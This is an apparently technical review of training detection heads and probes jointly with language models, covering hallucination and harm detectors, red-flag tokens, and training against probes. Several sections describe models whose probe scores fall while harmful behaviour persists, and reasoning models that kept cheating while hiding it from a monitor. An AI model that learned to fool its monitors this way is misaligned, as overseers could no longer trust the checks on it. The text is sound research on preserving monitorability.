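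The loss determines which of the backbone's hidden states the head pushes. Suppose a false date has three tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The first sum pushes all three towards "false" in proportion to their errors of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so it pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest scores, which may well be harmless words such as "born in". The second sum pushes only the third token. By the end of training, the head should therefore disturb far fewer hidden states than a head that labels every token.

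The table compares a linear probe on the frozen backbone with the same kind of head trained together with adapters. The scores are AUCs (also called AUROCs). LongFact questions require long factual answers and TriviaQA questions require short ones, and the training data included both kinds. HealthBench (medical questions) and MATH (mathematics problems) were not in the training data.

| Test | 8B, frozen | 8B, adapters | 70B, frozen | 70B, adapters |
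|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Adapters helped on every test, and about as much on the medical questions as on LongFact. If they had distorted the model's features, they should have helped less, or hurt, on unfamiliar data. The only hint of this is the 70-billion-parameter model's result on MATH, where AUC rose by just 0.011 and the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%.

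Two informal tests posted on web forums had less success with adapters. In one, the author fitted a linear probe for deception to role-play transcripts from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained adapters to make the model's deception easier for the fixed probe to detect. Detection improved on new role-play transcripts but got worse on other kinds of deception. Smaller adapters reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. Without a KL penalty, the model soon stopped writing coherent text. In the other test, a quick attempt at a classifier with adapters did worse than a linear probe, and its author suspected overfitting.

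The deception test used a Llama model of the same size as Obeso and colleagues did, so the variety of the data is a likely reason the results differed. Obeso and colleagues' 25,000 answers covered many subjects, while the deception test's role-play set was small and narrow. The deception test also kept its original probe throughout, and a newly trained one might still have detected the other kinds of deception.

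### How detection training affects the outputs

Obeso and colleagues trained the head and adapters on a weighted sum of two losses, (1 − λ) L_head + λ L_reg, where L_reg is either the ordinary next-token loss or a KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with KL divergence measured on the original model's answers to 750 prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

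| Training | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| Adapters, head's loss alone | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
| With next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
| With next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.888 |
| With KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.894 |
| With KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

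Training on the head's loss alone improved detection but made the model's answers much worse. Adding a KL penalty at λ = 0.5 kept 90% of the gain in AUC and reduced the KL divergence to 4% of its value without the penalty. Most of the improvement in detection therefore required little change in what the model writes. This would be expected if the head's loss can move hidden states mainly in directions that later layers barely use.

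The next-token loss was a less reliable safeguard. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.5 improved the win rate by 13 points, but the KL divergence went up slightly. Obeso and colleagues attribute such increases to overfitting. Another possible cause is that the training text came from five models, so the next-token loss also trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the other four, including their false statements. A KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its earlier predictions.

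The head's gradient, rather than the training text, probably explains most of the drop in quality. With the next-token loss weighted at λ = 0.9999, training is almost the same as in the generation-only run of the four-run comparison, and the win rate was 48.2%. At λ = 0.01, the win rate was 34.4%.

The win rate of 52.8% is not good evidence that the model with the KL penalty had improved. At λ = 0.9999 the KL penalty should leave the model almost unchanged and the win rate near 50%, but it was 46.3%, with a 90% interval of about 44% to 49%. The real uncertainty is evidently larger than these intervals, so a 3-point difference from 50% could easily be noise.

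Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some models trained with little regularisation became more likely to express uncertainty. The adapted 70-billion-parameter model, for example, still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the name. An adapted 8-billion-parameter model cited studies on collagen, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. The researchers selected these examples and call the observation anecdotal. They saw the effect only when the classifier head read the last layer. The language-model head reads the same hidden states, so pushing a hidden state along w directly raises the probability of any token whose vector points in a similar direction. Those tokens may include words that express doubt, although nobody seems to have checked.

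All these side effects are changes in outputs. The higher AUC shows that false details became easier to detect from the hidden states, but the experiments did not measure whether other features changed. The results therefore don't show whether the backbone amplified an existing signal, added a new one, or merged several.

### Adapters without a head

Ordinary fine-tuning might also make false statements easier to detect, in which case the head would account for less of the improvement. Most papers on detection heads lack a control for this, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They trained three models on question answering with adapters and no detection head, then tested how easily wrong answers could be detected.

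New linear probes were fitted to the hidden states before and after training with LoRA adapters. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones at both points.

| Model | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.710 → 0.769 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.775 → 0.728 | 0.867 → 0.868 | 0.781 → 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.736 → 0.741 |

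All five models that Obeso and colleagues trained with a head improved on LongFact, by 0.038 to 0.056, while the changes without a head average almost zero. The head's loss is the most plausible reason for such a consistent gain. A gain on one model, such as the 0.04 on Llama-3.1-8B, would be weak evidence on its own, because adapters trained without a head changed individual probe scores by −0.047 to +0.059.

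The two studies are not exactly comparable because Hu and colleagues tested each probe on its own model's answers, which training had changed, whereas Obeso and colleagues tested both kinds of head on text from the original model.

Detectors that use only the model's outputs gave different results. Some sample ten answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of error, while others use the probability the model assigns to its answer. After fine-tuning, the AUCs of most of these detectors rose, in one case by 14 points, although the models' accuracy improved by at most 6 points. Full fine-tuning produced much the same pattern in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

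Hu and colleagues attribute these gains to more uniform answers, as measured by variation in length. To test this without changing the weights, they gave the untuned Llama model examples of short answers in its prompt. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, the standard deviation of answer length fell from 4.7 to 2.4 tokens and detection improved. On the other two datasets, the variation did not fall and detection did not improve. Three datasets and one model can't establish the cause, but the result is a warning for studies of joint training, because a model's uncertainty can become easier to measure from its outputs even if its hidden states represent errors no more clearly than before.

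### A detection head in the middle of the model

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) compares a model that has a jointly trained head with a control that has none. The models answer questions from supplied documents, and the head flags tokens that the documents do not support. The questions concern facts that became public after the models' training data ended, and only about half can be answered from the documents. A model should therefore decline to answer when it has no supporting document.

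The three-layer head takes its input from the middle of the backbone. The two losses have equal weight (λ = 1), and both train LoRA adapters. For the control, Ridder and colleagues trained adapters on reference answers with the language loss alone.

In Llama2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC for separating supported from unsupported tokens in the middle layer from 78.9% to 89.6%. The control did not improve separation in any model and worsened it in Llama3-8B. These results agree with the average result of Hu and colleagues and are some of the most direct evidence that a detection head's gradient changes the features in a generative model's backbone. But they cover only the property the head was trained on, so other features may or may not have changed.

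Ridder and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B without the language loss. Detection AUROC was 92.7% with both losses and 93.1% with the detection loss alone. Also moving the head to the last layer raised it to 93.7%. The language loss therefore reduced detection performance very little, much like the KL penalty in Obeso and colleagues' study. With this run, the study covers roughly three parts of the four-run comparison, but it has no run with shuffled labels.

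The effect on behaviour was much larger. Llama2-7B's rate of unsupported answers fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, and it declined to answer 45.2% of the questions, close to the ideal of about 50%. Ridder and colleagues report no loss of language quality or relevance. They attribute the improvement to the clearer separation in the middle layer, because training included no explicit instruction to avoid unsupported claims.

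However, their control differs from the joint run in more than the missing head. As they write the joint objective, the language loss applies to the labelled responses, while the control trained on reference answers. Imitating labelled responses that contain unsupported claims should hardly reduce such claims, which is evidence that the head helped. But the dataset has responses from four models, and if each model trained on all of them, it could have learned to decline from the ones that decline more often. Training the control on the same responses would settle whether the head made the difference.

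The position of the adapters may partly explain why behaviour changed so much here, when Obeso and colleagues saw only occasional signs of caution. Ridder and colleagues put adapters throughout the model, so the language loss could train the layers above the head to use the clearer signal. Obeso and colleagues put them only below the head, and by default gave the language loss a weight of just 0.01. The layers above the head received changed hidden states but could not learn to use them.

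### Two harm detectors that look like joint training

Some harm detectors are trained with several losses, which resembles joint training, but they provide little evidence about a generator's features. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) describes a streaming monitor that classifies a chat model's answer token by token. It has two classifier heads, one for single tokens and one for the whole response, and a third loss penalises disagreement between them. The monitor is a separate model with its own backbone and no generation loss. Training it does not change the chat model, so this is classifier fine-tuning.

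The monitor's training labels illustrate a risk of joint training. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or benign. In the harmful sentences, the researchers labelled all nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. A head trained on these labels has to learn grammatical role as well as harm. If its gradient reached a generator's backbone, it could entangle the backbone's representations of harm and grammatical role.

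In *KID*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two heads on one backbone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts both images and text. A classifier head labels internet memes, and the language-model head learns to write the same label as a sentence, such as "This meme is harmful". The two losses again have equal weight. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 over all classes, on three tests of identifying the target or type of harm.

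| Test | Language-model head alone | Both heads |
|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 60.8 | 63.4 |
| MAMI, types of misogyny | 70.4 | 75.4 |
| ToxiCN, types of harm (Chinese) | 74.2 | 78.3 |

The classifier head makes the final decision in the model with both heads, while the other model generates its label as text. Some of the gain could therefore come from reading the same features better. Both losses also train the model to predict the same label, so they are unlikely to conflict. A chat model with a safety head must also generate text on other subjects, and the meme study did not test general text generation or examine hidden states.

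### Expressing the label as a token

A model's language-model head can also be used to flag harm, by producing a special token. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a reserved, previously unused token when they write something harmful. The service running the model hides this token from users and can block the answer when the token's probability passes a threshold.

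Their loss has three parts:

L = α₁ L_flag + α₂ KL_after + α₃ KL_benign

- L_flag is the negative log-probability of the flag, summed over positions in a harmful answer up to a randomly chosen point.
- KL_after keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have predicted without it.
- KL_benign keeps harmless conversations close to the original model's predictions.

The flag's stored vector plays a role similar to the weight vector w of a classifier head. But the flag competes with ordinary words for probability, so L_flag pushes a hidden state towards the flag's vector and away from the vectors of words that had high probability. A separate head doesn't compete with words, so its score can rise along a direction that leaves all word probabilities unchanged, if the backbone has one available.

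The competition has little effect on the model's predictions if the flag stays improbable. Suppose the original model never produces the flag, and training gives it probability q without changing the relative odds of the other tokens. The KL divergence of the new predictions from the original ones is −log(1 − q), which is about 0.001 nats at q = 0.001 and 0.69 nats at q = 0.5. Xhonneux and colleagues used thresholds of 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third, so even a slight rise in the flag's probability was enough for detection. On harmful text, however, L_flag keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

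All three models, with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, scored almost the same as before on tests of general knowledge and science. Xhonneux and colleagues ran few ablations because they lacked computing power, so it is unclear how much the two KL terms contributed to this. They did find that applying L_flag at every position up to the chosen point worked better than applying it only at that point. They did not measure how the training changed the models' features.

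For false statements, Obeso and colleagues tried another way of having a model give the label in words, by showing it one of its own sentences and asking whether it contained a hallucination. AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Training adapters to give the correct "Yes" or "No" barely helped, even though adapters trained with a linear head reached an AUC of about 0.9 at detecting false details in long answers. The tasks differ, since the yes-or-no question covers a whole sentence after the answer is complete, while the linear head judges each name or date as it appears. Still, it may be hard to train a model to report in words a signal that a linear head can easily read from the same model.

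## When the classifier's score is used to change behaviour

Once a head can detect harm, developers may want to train the model until its harm score is low, in the hope that its answers become safer too. This score-lowering loss sets the label t to 0 for every text, so for a logistic head the gradient at the hidden state changes from (p − t)w to

∂L_lower/∂h = p w

Training the score towards 0 makes no difference for harmless text, whose label was already 0. But if a harmful passage scores 0.98, the detection loss moves its hidden state towards "unsafe" with a strength of 0.02, while the score-lowering loss moves it towards "safe" with a strength of 0.98. The score-lowering loss therefore pushes hardest on the harmful passages with the highest scores. Applying both losses with equal weight to the same harmful passage gives a gradient of (2p − 1)w, which is zero when the score p is 0.5 and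 the two labels are equally likely.

### Two ways for the score to fall

A model that trains on its own answers can lower its average harm score by writing less harmful text, or by representing the same text in a way that scores lower. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these two routes in the gradient. In simplified form,

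∇ E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇ s(y)]

Here s(y) is the score of answer y, E is the average over the answers the model writes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term changes how likely each answer is, and the second changes the score of a given answer.

A low average classifier score doesn't by itself show whether the model's answers have changed or only their scores. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time, and the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.42. It falls to 0.18 if the model gives the harmful answer only 10% of the time, but also if the model answers exactly as before and the harmful answer's score drops to 0.3. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes training a coding model against a frozen probe.

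Developers can remove the second term by blocking the gradient that passes through the score, or by computing the score with a separate model, as in the Qwen3Guard experiment. Blocking the gradient doesn't freeze the hidden states, because the first term still updates the same weights.

### Fixed and refitted probes

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested score-lowering on two chat models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with refusal edited out. Each training step went roughly as follows:

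1. The model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. A probe at layer 19 scored every token of the answers.
3. The probe loss and a KL penalty updated LoRA adapters in every layer.
4. In some runs, the probe then trained again on labelled answers from a public dataset, using the updated model's hidden states.

The loss was in essence

L = average of max(0, 1 + s) + β KL

where s is positive for tokens that the probe considers harmful. A token with s = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while a token at −1 or below adds nothing and gets no gradient. The KL penalty kept the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones. Its weight β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

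With a fixed probe, the loss went to zero, but harmfulness on 100 test requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed detector can therefore stop tracking the behaviour it used to measure. Refitting the probe after each update made the training work much better. The table shows harmfulness on a second set of 40 requests, and how well a newly fitted linear probe could tell harmful from harmless text after training. The 16-part detector combines 16 probes on a learned transformation of the hidden state.

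| Model | Trained against | Harmfulness | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | nothing | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | refitted 16-part detector | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama | nothing | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama | fixed probe | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama | refitted probe | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Llama | refitted 16-part detector | 0.05 | 0.87 |

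The difference between fixed and refitted probes is large and appears in both models. The differences among refitted detectors are less certain, because another evaluation of the same Llama model on the same 40 requests gave 0.35 instead of 0.22.

Libon and colleagues also trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against refitted dishonesty probes. They measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 or 0.75 with detectors made of several probes. These figures are probably a little too high, because the test had only 100 questions and the researchers used its results to choose the best of up to 30 saved versions of each model. But this selection is unlikely to fully explain gains of 0.16 to 0.28.

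*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from ICML 2026, reports the same comparison of probes and the same main results. It is probably an earlier version of the harmfulness experiments, so it does not count as a replication.

### What remained detectable

New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after the backbone was trained against refitted detectors. Their AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. Each time the probe is refitted, it finds a direction that separates harmful from harmless text, and the next step trains the backbone to lower the score along that direction. Enough repetitions might have left no useful direction.

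Several features of the experiment may have prevented a larger loss. Training lasted at most 50 steps, the KL penalty limited changes on ordinary text, and the probe loss stopped applying to tokens once they scored low enough. Libon and colleagues leave open what stronger training would do. When they fitted a new probe after every update, instead of continuing to train the old one, harm became harder to detect in some later layers, though not in the best layer.

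The AUROC also hardly depends on whether the training worked. The AUROC for Llama is 0.90 whether it was trained against a fixed probe, which left it still giving many harmful answers, or against a refitted one. These probes are applied to prepared text, so the results show only that the models still represent harm in text they are given, not that a probe would catch the trained model's own remaining harmful answers. The evidence for dishonesty is further limited because a new probe reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK examples before training, and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

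Libon's continuously refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90° during training. This rotation may overstate how much the model's representation of harm changed, because probes fitted to an unchanged model can also differ a great deal. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten toxicity probes to the same model, each on a different sample of 500 examples. The average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.25, an angle of about 76°. Sampling noise should matter less for Libon's probes, because each refit started from the previous weights, but a run with the KL penalty alone would be needed to show how much of the rotation came from the probe loss.

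### What the models wrote instead

The models seldom learned to refuse. In the selected models trained against refitted detectors, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Some responses reinterpreted the request, for example by treating a "bomb" as a dish and giving a recipe. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Many were garbled text, such as endless repetition, especially from Mistral.

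This is a predictable result of a loss that penalises a score but gives the model no better answer to imitate. The KL penalty could not prevent this because it applied only to harmless conversations. It seems to have worked on those, since the selected models kept at least 95% of their average score on three general tests and refused at most 6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The honesty runs did not produce disrupted text. The Qwen model usually challenged the false premise or gave the information it had previously concealed.

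Removing the refusal direction changed the harmfulness scores of models trained against continuously refitted detectors by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama chat model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. So the new behaviour did not depend much on the usual refusal mechanism, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

The safety gain was also fragile under further training. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and the harmfulness of the one trained against the refitted 16-part detector rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama chat model stayed at 0.12 after the same training. Further training may easily override the small update from the adapters, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a large change in behaviour evidently need not involve a lasting change in the backbone.

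### Scoring with a frozen copy

Fel and colleagues used Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting and froze the whole detector, including the backbone that the probe reads. They kept a copy of the original model and scored each answer by how far the copy's hidden states lay along the difference between the harmful and harmless means. They used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Because the detector is frozen, a given answer always gets the same score, so the model can lower its average score only by writing something else.

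The frozen-copy method produced less harmful models than the refitted probes did at the same level of general ability, and harm remained easier to monitor in the trained model. The frozen copy may not explain the whole improvement, since the harm direction was also found differently. But the result shows that a harm score can change behaviour without any gradient passing through the hidden states it is computed from.

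Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models not to cheat on tasks. The original probe became much less reliable when the gradient passed through its score, even where the cheating stopped. It stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. In most settings, a refitted linear probe could detect the cheating again. The experiments included models of up to 32 billion parameters.

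They also distinguish several reasons why a probe might fail. The concept may have moved to another direction, the layer may no longer contain it, or it may persist in a form that only a non-linear detector can read. The model may therefore still represent the concept even when a new linear probe fails to detect it.

### Choosing training examples with a probe

Wehner and Fritz used probes in two ways on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic. For comparison, they also used an external text classifier to pick the pairs. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

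| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| External classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Training with the probes reduced toxicity less than training with the classifier, but left it much easier to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish the probe's preferred replies from its rejected ones. That explanation is incomplete, because no gradient passes through the probe in DPO. With either detector, the model is trained only on pairs of texts, and the classifier's pairs should also reward it for distinguishing toxic from harmless replies.

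The difference could instead come from the replies used to test the probes. If each model's probes were tested on its own replies, as the probes' training procedure suggests, the classifier-trained model may have produced fewer and milder toxic replies, which are harder to separate from the rest. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy.

Their second method is closer to joint training. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with the loss

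L = L_LM + λ p_toxic

where a fixed probe computed p_toxic from the average hidden state of a whole training batch. Averaging means that every token in the batch gets the same push, whatever it says. They also ran the language loss alone.

The penalty had little effect on toxicity, which was 38% with the language loss alone and 35% with the penalty, a difference of three replies in the 100 tested. In a separate set of runs, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 had no consistent effect. The original probe's AUC was 0.974 without the penalty and 0.942 with it, while a new probe's AUC was 0.958 without it and 0.973 with it. The model predicted ordinary encyclopedia text about equally well in both cases. The drop in the original probe's AUC weakly suggests that the penalty changed the features that probe used, but there is no sign that the penalty removed information about toxicity or damaged general language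 modelling.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers think developers should not train on such signals at all. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that they should train only on a model's outputs, never on its internal process or on the tools used to inspect that process. If training rewards a model for scoring well on an inspection tool, the tool may stop detecting misbehaviour just when it is most needed. Blocking the gradient doesn't fully answer this objection, because any use of the tool's results to change the model still selects for models that score well on it.

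His main evidence is an OpenAI experiment on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Penalising signs of cheating in the written reasoning helped at first. With more training, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning no longer showed signs of it. This is good evidence that the danger is real, but written reasoning is an output, and hidden states may respond differently to training.

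Libon and colleagues agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in 2026 that both the benefits and the risks of training on internal signals deserve more research. One argument for this research is that outputs are imperfect training signals too. A model can learn to give answers that only look honest, and the difference may show only in its hidden states. Another argument is that interpretability includes many tools, so training against one linear probe won't necessarily disable the others.

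The two sides disagree mainly about whether an independent check would still work after training on the classifier's score. The experiments so far favour further research, since new probes usually still work. But these probes are very similar to the ones used in training, and most of the tests concern harm or toxicity, which people can also judge from the text. Deception that leaves no trace in the output is more worrying, because nobody could easily tell whether a probe that detects no deception is right.

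Read literally, Mowshowitz's rule would also forbid joint training with a detection loss, because that loss acts on hidden states. But his reason for the rule applies much less to this kind of training, because the loss would rise if the model represented harmful text as harmless.

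## Limiting what the head's gradient reaches

Developers who train a head with a detection loss still have a lot of control over how much it changes the backbone. They can block the head's gradient, weaken or delay it, choose which layer the head reads, make the head deeper, or restrict which weights are updated. The most detailed comparisons come from heads built for other purposes, such as robot control or predicting tokens further ahead. Those heads' losses usually carry far more information than a safe-or-unsafe label, so the comparisons probably overstate both the damage a safety head can do and the benefit of letting its gradient through.

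### Blocking the gradient

With a stop-gradient in place, the head's loss trains only the head. The loss weight λ then hardly matters, because the two losses no longer update the same parameters. However, the backbone is no longer trained to compute features for the head.

A linear head reads one hidden state, so one stop-gradient is enough to keep its gradient out of the backbone. The action modules in many robot models are small transformers that read the backbone at every layer through attention, the operation that lets one token collect information from others. Each token has a key, which determines how strongly other tokens read it, and a value, which is the information they read. *FineART* places a stop-gradient on the backbone's keys and values at every layer. If even one layer lacked it, the gradient would reach all the backbone weights that feed into that layer.

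These robot models start from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and add an action module that outputs continuous movements. Driess and colleagues block the module's gradient from reaching the vision-language model, or backbone, and call this method "knowledge insulation". The backbone learns to predict the same movements, compressed into discrete tokens, through its language-model head, and also trains on ordinary images and text. Driess and colleagues argue that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone learns about actions in some other way, such as by predicting these tokens.

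In robot tests, blocking the gradient led to better instruction following than joint training without the image-and-text data. When those data were included, jointly trained robots could also follow instructions well, so a broad language loss provided some of the same benefit as the block. An older model from the same team, which had neither the block nor the action tokens, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table equally well. That comparison doesn't isolate the block's effect, because the action tokens also speed up learning. The robot tests were also small, with ten trials per task.

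Other developers also block the movement loss's gradient from reaching the backbone. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a laboratory robot model, reports that letting the gradient through made the backbone's features less reliable. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for blocking it.

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a head that is closer to a classifier. The head marks where in an image the robot's gripper will next touch something, and it trains with binary cross-entropy on every pixel. The backbone, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, trains on the action loss throughout. The table shows success rates in percent on four sets of simulated tasks.

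| Training | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Head, gradient open | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Head, gradient blocked (four versions) | 98.0–99.4 | 96.8–99.6 | 93.4–96.2 | 82.6–91.4 | 93.6–96.2 |

Most of the drop was in the Goal tasks, which depend heavily on understanding the instruction. Scores on two of the other three task sets rose slightly. The size of the effect is uncertain because the open-gradient run used a preliminary configuration and each version was trained only once. But a 29-point drop is too large to be evaluation noise, and in other preliminary experiments the Goal score fell from 94% to below 32%.

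The blocked versions did better than the model without a head because they feed the head's features back into the action module. In two of them, this feedback path started at zero and stayed weak, and their averages of 93.6% and 93.8% are barely above the 93.1% without a head. A safety head that only raises alarms has no feedback path, so blocking its gradient can at best leave generation unchanged.

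X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) has the opposite result. The company trained a model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone in four ways and measured each version's average progress on five real-robot tasks.

| Movement loss's gradient | Action-token loss | Task progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | yes | 57.0 |
| Blocked at first, then open | yes | 49.6 |
| Open | no | 36.6 |
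| Blocked throughout | yes | 31.9 |

With the gradient blocked, the movement loss fell more slowly and ended higher, so features trained on action tokens alone were apparently not enough for the action module. This run came last even though it met Driess and colleagues' condition for blocking. Scores on image questions were about the same in all four runs, with the blocked run marginally ahead, so blocking had little damage to prevent.

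Differences in the gradients may explain much of the disagreement. After early training, the movement loss contributed only about 5% of the update to X Square Robot's backbone, and its gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as the action-token gradient. The run also included image-and-text data. An and colleagues' model had no language loss, so nothing directly protected its understanding of instructions. But the studies also used different action tokens, optimisers and tests.

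How much worse a safety head performs when its gradient is blocked depends on what the backbone already represents. ShieldHead matched fine-tuned guard models with a frozen backbone, so blocking may make little difference for detecting harm. It made more difference for detecting false names and dates, where letting the gradient reach the backbone raised AUC by about 0.04.

### Medusa's extra heads

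A language model normally generates one token per pass. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds up to five heads that read the last hidden state and predict tokens further ahead. The model then checks several predictions in a single pass. More accurate heads produce more usable predictions, so the speedup indirectly measures the heads' accuracy.

Each head computes

softmax(W₂(SiLU(W₁h) + h))

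where SiLU is a smooth function that is zero at zero. W₂ starts as a copy of the language-model head and W₁ starts at zero, so every new head begins by predicting the next token. This is a much better start than random weights, but it doesn't make the first gradient harmless. For a head that should predict the token k places after the next one, the gradient at the hidden state is

Σ p(y′ | x) u(y′) − u(yₖ)

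where yₖ is that later token. The language-model head's gradient has the same form, with the next token in place of yₖ. The new head therefore starts by pushing the hidden state away from the model's correct next-token predictions and towards a later word.

Cai and colleagues worried that the heads' large initial loss would distort the backbone, so they trained the heads alone first. They then trained everything jointly on

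L_LM + λ₀ Σₖ 0.8ᵏ Lₖ

with λ₀ = 0.2, LoRA adapters on the backbone, and a learning rate four times as high for the heads as for the backbone. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with GPT-4 grading its answers from 0 to 10.

| Training | Answer quality | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.17 | – |
| Heads only, backbone frozen | 6.23 | 2.18 |
| Heads first, then joint | 6.18 | 2.83 |
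| Joint from the start | 5.93 | not reported |

Freezing the backbone preserved quality but lost a good deal of speed. The frozen model's score differs from the original's by 0.06 even though they have the same backbone, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The drop from joint training without a warm-up is four times as large. With the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its quality, but a 13-billion-parameter version still lost 0.14 points, so either the warm-up only partly protected the larger model or the noise is larger than this estimate.

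For models whose original training data were unavailable, Cai and colleagues used text generated by the model itself. Training the backbone on this text lowered quality even without extra heads, so they trained it to match the original model's probabilities instead and cut λ₀ to 0.01. Quality then stayed within 0.07 points of the original in both models they tested. In a study of safety heads, a run trained only on generation would reveal quality loss that the head didn't cause.

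### Weights, schedules and load balancing

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the losses. X Square Robot puts a weight of 0.01 on its two token-prediction losses, which are about 100 times as large as its movement loss, so the weighted losses are on a similar scale. *Mixture of Debaters* (2026) also uses a weight of 0.01, because its model trains on text it wrote itself. The language loss on such text is low, and an auxiliary loss can easily dominate it. A safety head's loss could do the same if the head trains on the model's own answers. The head's share of the backbone's update, like the 5% that X Square Robot measured, is much easier to compare between experiments than λ.

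The best-studied auxiliary loss in language models is the load-balancing loss of mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router is in effect a small classifier head. It takes the dot product of the hidden state u with a vector eᵢ for each expert and turns the result into a score. Left alone, it may send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add the loss

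L_balance = α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i receives relative to an equal split, and Pᵢ is its average score over the T tokens. With a sigmoid router, the gradient at a token's hidden state is

∂L_balance/∂u = (α/T) Σᵢ fᵢ σ′(u·eᵢ) eᵢ

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Training therefore pushes hidden states away from the vectors of busy experts, whatever the text is about.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) balanced the experts without this gradient in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They added a bias to each expert's score only when choosing experts, and lowered that bias after each step if the expert had received too many tokens. The table compares this method with the usual balancing loss at α = 0.001. Perplexity is the exponential of the language loss, so lower is better. Overload is how far the most heavily loaded expert was above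 an equal share.

| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Load-balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias without gradient | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Load-balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias without gradient | 7.92 | 4% |

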